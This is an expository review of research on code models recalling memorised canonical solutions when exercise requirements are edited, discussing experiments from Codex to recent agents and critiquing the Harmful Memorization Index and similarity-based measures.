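Some programming exercises are so popular that thousands of copies of the same answer are online. Such an answer is called a *canonical solution*, and a model that has memorized it can solve the exercise without using most of the task's text. In late 2022, two research groups tested for this by changing the requirements of well-known exercises. Both used Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote each program in one go and couldn't run or correct it, so it was not an agent.

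### The 99th element

While building the *DS-1000* benchmark from Stack Overflow questions, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a model could answer such questions from memory. They ran a pilot study on numpy-100, a set of 100 short exercises for the Python library NumPy. GitHub users had copied the set more than 4,700 times.

The researchers wrote reworded and edited versions of 20 of the exercises and had Codex write ten programs for each version. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in an array of 6 × 7 × 8 numbers.

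| Version | Example | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Find the 100th element | 72.5% |
| Reworded | The same question in other words | 50.8% |
| Edited | Find the 99th element | 23.6% |

Rewording the questions alone lowered Codex's score by 21.7 points, and changing their meaning lowered it by another 27.2. In 36% of cases, Codex gave the original answer to the edited question. If that 36% is a share of all the programs written for edited questions, nearly half of the incorrect programs repeated the original answer.

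The 99th-element edit can't distinguish a model that repeats the published solution from one that makes an off-by-one error, though. Python counts positions from zero, so the published solution for the 100th element is `np.unravel_index(99, (6, 7, 8))`, which returns (1, 5, 3). The edited question needs 98 in place of 99 and returns (1, 5, 2). A model that used 99 from the new question without subtracting one would write exactly the published line. Asking for the 120th element would have avoided this, because the old solution would contain 99, the off-by-one solution 120 and the correct one 119.

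On DS-1000 itself, the effect was much smaller. Requirement edits lowered Codex's score from 47.2% to 38.2%, and rewordings lowered it from 53.2% to 49.8%. Lai and colleagues suggest the effect was smaller because fewer copies of the Stack Overflow solutions were online. The drop varied between libraries, from 3.6 points for Pandas to 34.6 for PyTorch, which had only 11 edited problems.

*DSCodeBench* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes DS-1000 for vague tasks and ambiguous wording. Vague wording could explain low scores in general, but it is a weaker explanation for why scores drop after a question is edited, since the original question was usually just as vague.

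### The sum instead of the product

A month later, *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, 2022) tested an older version of Codex on 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a programming practice site. Codex solved 111 without any worked examples and the other four with up to three worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the problems.

| What Codex received | Solved |
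|---|---|
| The full problem | 111 of 115 |
| The problem without its input and output formats | 84 of 100 |
| Only the first sentence, which didn't state the objective | 33 of 88 |
| The problem with a different objective | 3 of 20 |

The two middle rows are deletions, not requirement edits, but they show how much Codex could supply from memory. Guessing might explain some of the 84 successes, because many exercises read and print data in similar ways, but it is a poor explanation for the 33. One prompt said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, as the full problem required, and read its input in the right format.

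The last row tests requirement edits. One exercise asked for the sum of the numbers in a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex still wrote a program that printed the sum. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, that gives 9 instead of 24. (A test with 1, 2 and 3 would have missed the mistake, because their sum and their product are both 6.)

Codex had failed only four of the 115 original problems without examples, so at least 16 of the 20 pairs were competent pairs, and Codex failed the edited task in at least 13 of those. Karmakar and D'Ambros report that it "often" returned code for the original problem, but they don't say how many of the 17 failures were of this kind. They also ran each prompt only once and had no rewording control. They don't explain how they graded the edited problems, but they must have used something other than HackerRank's own tests, which would have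 accepted the sum.

### Slots in the problem statement

Karmakar and D'Ambros also proposed a more systematic test, an early form of the template method. They wrote problem statements with slots that a script could fill with different values. In one, a function must double every character of one kind in a text and triple every character of another, and the slots hold values such as "letter", "number" or "question mark". They prepared more than ten such problems, with up to eight slots and 250 variants each. Comparing success rates for each value shows which values make models fail more often.

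They describe results for three of these problems:

- **Logical operators.** The original task, from HumanEval, combines two strings of zeros and ones with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two digits differ. Codex solved it, but failed when the statement asked for NAND, which gives 0 only where both digits are 1, or for XNOR, the opposite of XOR.
- **Fizz Buzz.** This interview exercise replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". Codex coped with almost every other pair of numbers. In some variants, however, it turned "twenty-three" into 2 minus 3.
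- **Hashing.** The task is to convert a text into a code of fixed length using a named method, such as MD5 or SHA-512. Codex solved 67% of the variants.

The test strings for the NAND variant need to include a position where both digits are 0, because XOR and NAND differ only in that case. Otherwise, the old XOR program would pass.

Codex usually followed the new numbers in Fizz Buzz, even though few exercises have a more familiar solution. A familiar solution is therefore not enough to make a model ignore an edit, which limits what the changed objectives can prove. Codex may have followed the new numbers because changing a constant is easier than changing an operation, or because it saw Fizz Buzz with other numbers during training.

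### Three problems turned around

In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (June 2023), Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues looked more closely at how the programs failed. They reversed the requirement in three beginners' exercises from Aizu Online Judge, a Japanese programming site, and read all 20 programs that Codex wrote for each edited exercise.

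| Original task | Edited task | Solved original | Solved edited | Followed the edit | Stale solutions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether values are in ascending order | Check for descending order | 71% | 40% | 80% | 3 of 20 |
| Print values in ascending order | Print them in descending order | 54% | 35% | 95% | None |
| Check whether a circle lies inside a rectangle | Check whether a rectangle lies inside a circle | 22% | 0% | 40% | 2 of 20 |

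(The paper's text gives the fall from 71% to 40% for the printing exercise, but its table of results gives it for the checking exercise. The table must be right, since three stale solutions would not fit beside 19 programs that followed the edit.)

Of the 60 programs for edited tasks, 45 failed, but only five of those were stale solutions. In the printing exercise, 19 of the 20 programs tried to put the values in descending order, yet only seven passed. The programs usually failed because of small faults, such as reading input that wasn't there, printing extra text or leaving out a line break. A tester who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that Codex was ignoring the word "descending".

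The change also made the circle exercise harder, because the program now has to measure the distance from the circle's centre to all four corners of the rectangle and check that none exceeds the radius. All eight programs that tried this failed. Codex had solved only 22% of the original exercises, so its score had little room to fall.

The samples are also small. The original scores can't come from 20 programs, since 71% of 20 isn't a whole number. They probably come from the 100 programs per problem that Shirafuji and colleagues generated in another experiment. If Codex's chance of success on the printing exercise had stayed at 54%, it would still have produced seven or fewer correct programs out of 20 about 7% of the time.

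The same paper includes controls that reword problems without changing the task. Replacing "ascending" with "increasing" in two problems made no significant difference, and neither did other synonyms. But replacing variable names with long random strings lowered the average score on ten problems from 54.9% to 34.0%. This relative fall of 38% is not far from the fall of about half on the reversed problems.

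ChatGPT was less sensitive than the older Codex to how problems were presented. When the researchers laid out the course's 40 problems in five different ways, Codex's score ranged from 30.9% to 39.9%, while ChatGPT's stayed between 88.6% and 90.1%. They didn't test ChatGPT on the three reversed problems.

### Python that counts from one

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, July 2023) kept the problems the same but changed a rule of the programming language. Its invented language, ThonPy, is identical to Python except that it counts positions from one instead of zero, so the first item in a list is `items[1]` rather than `items[0]`. Languages such as R and MATLAB also count from one, so the rule itself is not unusual.

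The functions must return the same results as before, but their code has to change. Ordinary Python is therefore the stale solution, though it still works for the many functions that never refer to a position by number. Wu and colleagues ran the reference solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems under the new rule and found 53 that no longer passed. These 53 problems are like discriminating inputs because they are the ones that can reveal a stale solution.

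As a comprehension check, the models also had to predict the output of very simple ThonPy programs, such as one that looks up an item in a list.

| Model | 53 problems in Python | The same problems in ThonPy | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.6% | 15.7% | 31.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 29.2% | 7.4% | Not reported |

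GPT-3.5 scored 97.1% on the same check in ordinary Python, so it had largely failed to apply the new rule even to simple programs. GPT-4 applied the rule to most simple programs but wrote a correct function less than half the time. GPT-4's failures are more informative because they can't all come from misreading the instruction.

GPT-4 also did better with ten attempts at each problem than with one, writing at least one correct ThonPy program for 64.9% of the 53 problems.

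On all 164 problems, GPT-4's score fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. Together with the scores on the 53, this implies a fall from about 90% to 81% on the other 111, where the reference solution works under either rule. New instructions can therefore cause errors even where repeating the reference solution would have been correct. Some of GPT-4's own programs may have used positions where the reference solution didn't, and others may have adjusted a position that needed no adjustment.

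Wu and colleagues counted only whether a program passed, so their results don't show whether a failed program was ordinary Python or an attempt at ThonPy that changed one position and missed another.

### Small edits across 51 models

By March 2024, Xia and colleagues had run such tests on 51 models. Scores were on average 24% lower on 100 edited HumanEval problems than on the original versions of the same problems. Comparing the edited problems with all 164 originals would have hidden most of this effect, showing a drop of only 5.0%, because the 100 chosen for editing were easier than the rest.

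Models with extra training to follow instructions scored 7.6% lower on the edited problems than on the 164-problem baseline, while base models, which lack that training, scored less than 1% lower. This is surprising, because one would expect a model trained to follow instructions to pay more attention to a changed one. Xia and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had memorized the benchmark.

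Wording may account for part of the difference. The researchers also made longer and shorter versions of all 164 problems without changing their meaning. Instruction-trained models scored 3.4% lower on the longer versions and 4.0% lower on the shorter ones, about half their loss on the edited problems. Base models did slightly better on both.

The strongest models of the time also differed in how far their scores fell. GPT-4 and Claude 3 both solved 82.3% of HumanEval, but GPT-4 solved 76% of the edited problems and Claude 3 solved 81%.

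### Wrong answers and old answers

People often cite these experiments together as evidence that models recite memorized code, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Experiment | Model | Result on original tasks | Result on edited tasks | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, November 2022 | Codex | 72.5% | 23.6% | 36% of cases |
| Karmakar and D'Ambros, December 2022 | Codex | 111 of 115 | 3 of 20 | "Often", with no count |
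| Shirafuji and colleagues, June 2023 | Codex | 49% on average | 25% on average | 5 of 60 programs |
| Wu and colleagues, July 2023 | GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% | Not counted |
| Xia and colleagues, March 2024 | 51 models | Baseline | 24% lower on average | Not counted |

In the two experiments with counts, stale solutions made up nearly half of the failures on the NumPy exercises but only 11% of those on the three reversed problems. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this gap. Many of the NumPy exercises need a single line of code, which leaves few ways to be wrong other than giving the old answer. The Aizu exercises need a complete program that reads its input and prints its output in an exact format, so there are many more ways to fail. The NumPy answers were also unusually widespread, which is why the researchers picked them.

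For the other experiments, the share of stale solutions could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly all. If the failed programs still exist, a tester can get the missing counts just by running them on the discriminating inputs. Xia and colleagues published every program their models wrote, so anyone could do this for their 100 edited problems.

### Tests on newer models

Codex and GPT-4 are years behind current systems, and later experiments only partly fill the gap. CTF-Code, from May 2025, found similar drops in models up to early 2025 but also scored programs only as right or wrong. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models on problems with rules that contradict what is normally true. Their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%. Based on the models' written reasoning, which is better evidence than a score alone, the paper attributes the drop to recited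 knowledge. But the models had only 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

A search found no reruns of the five experiments on models from 2026. The closest equivalent is AlgoBench, which uses larger edits. Fewer than one in five of the failed programs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AlgoBench reused the old algorithm.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) provides more direct evidence that recent models still remember public code. In this benchmark, agents build whole projects from a specification, and each of the 186 tasks comes from a public GitHub repository. The researchers split each agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and measured what share also appeared in the original project. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the overlap exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and 75% on 13, and reached 98.4% on one. Two other models had more than 50% overlap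 on at least 24 tasks, while eight had no tasks above 50%.

A large overlap with the original code did not guarantee that the agent had completed the task. Reproducing that code was not a mistake, since the specifications described the original projects. If one requirement had changed, recalling the code could have produced a solution to the old requirement, but *E2E-SWE* didn't test altered specifications.

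## When reusing old code is a fault: the Harmful Memorization Index

Code that matches a published solution is a fault only if it does the wrong thing. Recalling `total >= 50` does no harm when the shop only rephrases its rule, and most programmers would write the same line.

The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) is meant to measure only harmful reuse, where the task has changed and the old code no longer fits. It grew out of *Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in March 2025 with a different score. The revised version, which lists Zhang first, is the source of the 1,518 edited tasks mentioned in earlier sections. The latest revision dates from October 2026 but tests only Qwen-2.5 and Llama models, which are open models from 2024.

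### Making and checking the pairs

The original tasks come from the benchmarks MBPP+, which has 378 short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 longer tasks that rely on software libraries. For each task, GPT-5 changed one element of the reference solution's logic and then wrote a description to match the new code.

One MBPP+ exercise converts a number to binary, so 8 becomes 1000. GPT-5 added a step that reverses the digits, which changes the result to 0001. In a BigCodeBench task, it replaced `heapq.nlargest` with `heapq.nsmallest`, and the description changed from "the k largest numbers" to "the k smallest numbers".

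Zhang and colleagues checked each pair in three ways:

- A language model judged whether the new description matched the new code and whether the two tasks were about equally hard.
- The new reference solution had to pass the tests for the edited task.
- Human annotators rated the pair on the same criteria as the language model. If most of them rejected it, or they reached no majority, GPT-5 had to make a new version.

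The annotators accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ pairs and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench pairs at the first attempt, so about 67 pairs went back. They also compared the difficulty of the two tasks in each pair:

| Benchmark | Edited task easier | About the same | Edited task harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| BigCodeBench | 10% | 79% | 11% |

Added difficulty can't explain much of the drop in scores on BigCodeBench. If a model failed every edited task in the "harder" group and did as well as before on the rest, its score would fall by roughly 11%, but the average fall was 46%. People and models may find different things hard, though. A programmer can look up the formula for dodecagonal numbers as easily as the one for decagonal numbers, while a model working from memory has probably seen one formula more often than the other.

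The tests are a weaker part of the design. For MBPP+, Zhang and colleagues kept the original test inputs and ran the new reference solution on them to get the new expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, they built new tests for every edited task, so a lower score there could partly reflect stricter tests. They don't report checking, on either benchmark, that the old reference solution fails the new tests. In the binary exercise, the old program still passes on inputs such as 5 and 9 because 101 and 1001 read the same in both directions, so the tests need at least one number like 8 (1000).

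### How the index works

The index combines two measurements. The first, *S*, is the average similarity between the programs a model writes for the edited tasks and the reference solutions to the *original* tasks. It compares syntax trees and runs from 0 to 1. The second is the relative accuracy drop, or RAD:

RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on edited tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

HMI = S × RAD

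Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 27.6% of the original tasks in one of the experiments and about 17.3% of the edited ones, which gives a RAD of 0.3729. The similarity was 0.1922, so:

HMI = 0.1922 × 0.3729 = 0.0717

Because the index multiplies the two numbers, it is high only if both are high. A model that reuses old code without losing accuracy scores zero, and so does one that fails the edited tasks with code that looks nothing like the old solutions.

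RAD becomes unstable when a model can barely solve the original tasks. If it falls from 6% to 3%, it has lost half its score, but only three tasks in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the index only for models that solve at least 50 original tasks and at least 10% of the benchmark. This rule is looser than requiring competent pairs, because it applies to the model as a whole. A model that solves 40% of the originals qualifies, and the 60% it couldn't solve stay in the calculation. (The rule also slips once. Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved 9.5% of BigCodeBench and should have no index, but the breakdown by type of edit lists one of 0.1740.)

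The index also has a version for individual tasks, called iHMI. With one attempt at each task in a competent pair, the accuracy drop is 1 if the model fails the edited task and 0 if it solves it. The product is then the program's similarity to the old solution if the program fails, and zero if it passes.

### Results by model size

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 reword every original task without changing its meaning, and scored the programs for the reworded tasks with the original tests. These are the results for the six Qwen-2.5 Instruct models, whose sizes are in billions of parameters:

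| Size | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ reworded | MBPP+ edited | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench reworded | BigCodeBench edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 57.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 19.6% |
| 14 | 70.4% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 36.6% | 24.6% |
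| 32 | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

On MBPP+, the mean relative drop was 0.118 for the edited tasks and 0.000 for the reworded ones. The second figure is zero because all six models did slightly better on the reworded tasks and the formula counts any gain as zero. Without that rule, the means would be about 0.113 and −0.019, so the rule hides a small gain from rewording but doesn't create the gap between edited and reworded tasks.

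On BigCodeBench, the mean drop, excluding the smallest model, was 0.459 for edited tasks and 0.054 for reworded ones, so new wording alone seems to explain only about an eighth of the loss. But the reworded tasks kept their old tests while the edited tasks got new ones, so this control can't measure any effect of the new tests. MBPP+ is a cleaner comparison because the original and edited tasks use the same inputs. The loss on MBPP+ shrinks steadily as models get larger, and the largest model does better on the edited tasks than on the originals.

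That gain gives the 32-billion-parameter model an HMI of zero on MBPP+, even though it may have ignored some edits. It solved 284 of the 378 original tasks and 292 of the edited ones. Those totals are consistent with either solving the edited versions of all 284 tasks or failing 86 of them and solving the 94 edited tasks whose originals it had failed.

### Results by type of edit

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the drop for each of their types of edit that had at least 50 tasks on a benchmark.

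| What changed | MBPP+ tasks | Drop, 0.5B model | Drop, 14B model | BigCodeBench tasks | Drop, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint | 86 | 38.2% | 23.6% | 185 | 33.3% |
| Direction (`max` to `min`) | 68 | 33.3% | 0% | 50 | 36.4% |
| Preparation of the data | 58 | 34.5% | 7.3% | 385 | 45.1% |
| One function for another | 52 | 8.7% | 5.1% | 393 | 30.0% |
| A constant | 36 | | | 37 | |
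| A single operator | 36 | | | 18 | |
| Order of operations | 12 | | | 20 | |
| A stage added or removed | 10 | | | 50 | 40.0% |
| Other | 20 | | | 2 | |

(Both models are Qwen-2.5 Instruct.)

Reversing the direction of a simple exercise lowered the small model's score by a third, but the larger 14B model solved 55 of the reversed exercises, compared with 49 of the 68 originals. Constraints, which include limits like the shop's, remained the hardest type of change for the larger model on MBPP+.

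Function swaps and changes to data preparation make up 68% of the BigCodeBench edits but 29% of those on MBPP+, so a model's overall result depends partly on which edits GPT-5 chose. Some of the percentages are also based on very few tasks. For example, the 40% drop for added or removed stages is a fall from 15 solved tasks to nine.

### What the similarity score adds

Only the similarity score can make HMI a measure of *reuse*, because the drop in accuracy would be the same whatever the failed programs looked like. The published figures suggest that the score adds little. On MBPP+, the index falls from 0.0722 for the 0.5B model to 0.0113 for the 14B model. Dividing each index by its accuracy drop gives a similarity of about 0.27 for both models, so the whole fall in the index comes from the smaller drop in accuracy. The larger model's code looked just as similar to the old solutions, though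 a reader who saw only the two indices might think otherwise.

Many of the reported similarities lie between 0.15 and 0.33, a range that is also hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.27 could mean that about a quarter of the programs are near copies of the old solution, or that all of them share a few ordinary features with it, such as a loop and a return statement.

Correct programs also raise *S*. In the heap task, the old and new reference solutions differ in one function name, so a program that matches the new solution is also very close to the old one. Smaller edits make this problem worse, and the pipeline deliberately makes small edits.

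The March 2025 version partly fixed this by subtracting each program's similarity to the new reference solution from its similarity to the old one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs had an average similarity of 0.157 to the old solutions and 0.230 to the new ones. Programs from the other three models without further training were also more similar to the new solutions, so the similarity part of the score was zero for all four models. HMI drops the subtraction, so similarity to the old solution counts even when the program is closer to the new one.

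Multiplying two averages causes another problem, because the programs that resemble the old solutions may not be the ones that fail. Suppose a model solves two original tasks, then writes programs for the edited versions with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the old solutions. If one of the two fails, the product is the same whichever one it is.

| | S | RAD | HMI | Mean of the two iHMI values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
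| The program at 0.9 fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The program at 0.1 fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

HMI can't distinguish a failed near-copy from a correct program that resembles the old one. The per-task version can, but it still relies on the assumption that a failed program resembling the old solution also behaves like it.

### Running the old tests instead

A more direct method is to run each failed program on the discriminating inputs and check for the old answers.

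In an example from the March 2025 version, the original task is to find the area of a rectangle from its two sides. In the edited task, the inputs are the perimeter and one side. For a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, the other side is 4 and the area is 12.

| Program | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (14 − 2 × 3) / 2 × 3 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | (14 − 2 × 3) × 3 | 24 |
| Old solution | 14 × 3 | 42 |

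Qwen had responded to the edit but forgotten to halve the remainder. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless presented this as an example of memorization, since the model solved the original task and failed the rewritten one. Running the old solution on the new input would have shown that Qwen had not reused it, because the old solution returns 42 and Qwen's code returned 24. Two versions of the model with further training did reuse the old program, multiplying the perimeter by the side. Zhang and colleagues described that result as mathematically meaningless.

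The revised version has a similar gap. It prints ten tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved in their original form and failed after the edit. For each task, it gives both descriptions, both reference solutions and GPT-5's assessment of whether they match, but not the model's program. One task is to check whether every item in a list equals a given item, and the edit makes the comparison ignore capitalization. The edited description says to convert everything to lower-case strings first. A program could fail because it still treats "Blue" and "blue" as different, which would be stale, or because it crashes when it tries to put the number 7 in lower case.

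For MBPP+, the direct count would take very little work. The edited tasks keep the original inputs, so each input already has an old and a new expected output. A script can keep the inputs where the two differ and count how many failed programs return the old output on all of them. Some BigCodeBench tasks would take more work. The function in the heap task makes its own random list, so its output changes from run to run. A tester would have to check whether the numbers it returns are the largest or the smallest in the list it also returns.

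Other research suggests that resemblance is a poor guide to behaviour. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, 2026) gave four open models the opening lines of functions from their training data to complete. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and counted how often everything matched, including return values, errors and changes to files. They treated a match on at least 80% of inputs as equivalent behaviour.

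For the largest model, a standard measure of textual similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved equivalently. Of the functions it flagged as similar, 66.9% behaved differently. Meeus and colleagues also tried measures based on syntax trees, the kind of comparison that HMI uses. No measure of any type had a correlation above 0.53 with the results of running the code. The best substitute for running the code was a language model used as a judge, which found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

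*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports the same weakness in measures that compare programs without running them. These measures perform worst on pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently, or the reverse. Requirement edits are designed to create such pairs. For example, `total >= 50` and `total > 50` look almost the same but must behave differently.

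A general score for similar behaviour would miss narrow edits too. The shop's two programs give the same result for all but one possible total, so they would count as equivalent under an 80% threshold.

### Old answers and old methods

Running the old tests can miss reuse when a model applies the old method to the new problem and gets an answer that is wrong for both. Mathematics benchmarks show how much reuse this kind of check can miss, because each problem has one answer and the old one is easy to recognise.

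In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 competition math problems so that the original method no longer worked and every answer changed. All 18 models scored lower on the edited problems. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. But for 15 of the models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the original problem's answer.

Huang and colleagues then read 20 errors by hand and attributed a much larger share of the failures to memorization, about 40% for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted cases where a model assumed that an old condition still held or used the old technique without checking whether it still applied. Twenty errors is a small sample, and deciding why a solution went wrong takes judgement. Still, a count of old answers is a good measure of stale solutions but is best read as a minimum for reuse of every kind.

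In one edited problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen to speak in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first and third speakers both sit next to the second. The correct answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes replaced this condition with the original one, that the three sit together, and gave the original answer of 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

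*ReverseMath* (2026) uses the term "answer anchoring" for when a model answers a changed problem with the original problem's answer. It finds less of this on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, decided that a number of feet could not be negative, and replaced it with 20, the answer to the original problem. The reuse is obvious from the final answer, but comparing the model's working with the old solution could easily have missed it, because most of the working was right for the new problem.

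### What the index can't show about training

Zhang and colleagues caution that a high HMI does not show that a task was in a model's training data. Their rewording control suggests that new wording is probably not the main cause of the drop, but they acknowledge that the edited tasks may be less familiar, or that models may be generally bad at adapting to changed requirements. They also can't guarantee that the two tasks in every pair are equally hard.

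Showing that code came from training data takes a different experiment. Meeus and colleagues compared each model with an earlier or less trained version that had not yet seen the relevant data. They counted a function as memorized only if the later model reproduced its behaviour and the earlier one did not, and they looked for cases that comparing text would miss. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met these conditions.

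In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model wrote a differently structured function that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier model's version matched on none. Because the values are arbitrary, the match is hard to explain unless the later model had seen the code. But the later model had also trained on other data, so some of the apparent memorization may just reflect better programming ability.

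The comparison would reveal less for a short exercise. Almost any competent model can write `heapq.nlargest(k, numbers)` without having seen that task. If it writes the same line when the task is to return the smallest numbers, the old tests show that the program still solves the original task, but not where the line came from.

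## Why an edit is ignored, and what training changes

A stale solution shows that an agent ignored a requirement edit, but not why. Suppose the shop's rule changes from "Gift-wrap parcels only if the customer asks" to "Gift-wrap parcels unless the customer declines", and the agent still writes `wrap=False`. It may be reproducing a published solution to a similar task. Even if it has never seen such a task, it may be following the usual convention of leaving optional extras off by default. It may have missed the word "unless". The new rule may also be too hard for it, though that is unlikely with an edit this simple.

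The four explanations predict different patterns of failure:

| Explanation | Where failures should be most common | What the failed programs should return | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a published solution | Famous tasks | The old answers | Disguising the task |
| Preference for the usual convention | Edits that ask for something unusual, even in new tasks | The conventional answers | Choosing edits that move towards the convention |
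| Failure to notice the changed words | Any small edit | The old answers | Pointing out the change |
| Inability to solve the less common variant | Harder or rarer variants | Mostly answers that are wrong for both tasks | More attempts, or a hint about the method |

It is hard to tell whether a model is recalling a solution or following a convention, because published solutions usually follow the convention. Both also depend on training data, since a model learns conventions from the many programs in it. But a model can apply a convention to a new task, while it can recall a solution only if that particular task was in the training data.

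### Evidence of recall

Models remember public code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of an issue, without access to the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but only 53% on issues from repositories outside SWE-bench. In a second test, the models wrote the corrected function from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of their five-token sequences matched the developer's version, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

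The 53% measures how often a model can guess the right file from an issue alone. For example, the fix for a complaint about logging in is probably in a file with "login" or "auth" in its name. So only the 23-point difference suggests memory, and part of it may come from knowing how a popular project arranges its files. A programmer who had worked on Django for years could name the right file without remembering the fix.

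OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that newer models had memorized more specific details. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the new pattern for checking usernames. However, GPT-5 could see the published fix and spent 15 turns trying to elicit such details from each model. The audit therefore shows what models can recall when prompted repeatedly, which may be more than they use in ordinary work.

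The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model recalled this unprompted, and the same memory could make it fail if somebody edited the task to ask for something else.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores.

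### How much familiarity helps

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much agents depend on recognising a project. They kept the bug and the required behaviour the same but disguised SWE-bench Verified repositories in four ways: rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within each file, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

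With all four disguises in place, the success rates of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single disguise. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository.

To check whether a disguise makes any repository harder to work with, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to issues written after the models' release. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rate held up. The loss on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably comes from familiarity with the benchmark, so it is stronger evidence of that familiarity than the ability to name a file.

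This evidence still comes from tasks whose requirements haven't changed. An agent that relies on memory when the remembered fix is right might stop doing so when the issue asks for something different. If recall does cause stale solutions, disguising an *edited* task should instead raise the agent's score, because the agent would no longer recognise the task and recall its old solution.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes treating identical solutions across independent sessions as another sign of recall, because a model that reasons will vary its solutions. This works poorly for small edits. Most programmers would write `total > 50` every time, and so would a model that had never seen the shop's rule. An agent that always writes `wrap=False` could also be following a convention rather than recalling a solution.

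### Two attempts to separate memory from understanding

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (April 2026) tried to measure memorization without knowing a model's training data. They assumed that a model with a memorized answer does well on familiar text and fails suddenly when the text changes, while a model that understands the task gets worse gradually. For each task they made five increasingly different versions, either by paraphrasing the description or by giving variables random names. They collected three answers to each version and defined *sensitivity* as the largest fall in average score from one version to the next.

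Two invented sets of scores show how the measure works:

| Pattern | Scores on the original and five altered versions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.34, 0.32, 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Gradual | 0.90, 0.78, 0.66, 0.54, 0.42, 0.30 | 0.12 |

Both models lose 0.60 in total, but only the first looks as if it had memorized the task.

The study tested eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, leaked into training data. Surprisingly, sensitivity on Defects4J was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other bug-fixing benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to fix such bugs in general instead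 of memorizing them.

The paper acknowledges that both high and low sensitivity can be misleading. High sensitivity may mean that a model lacks the knowledge to handle the altered version of a task. Low sensitivity may mean that it has seen so many copies of the task that it recognises it in almost any wording. The second possibility matters for requirement edits because every alteration in the study preserved the task's meaning, so an agent that always returned the old program would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score.

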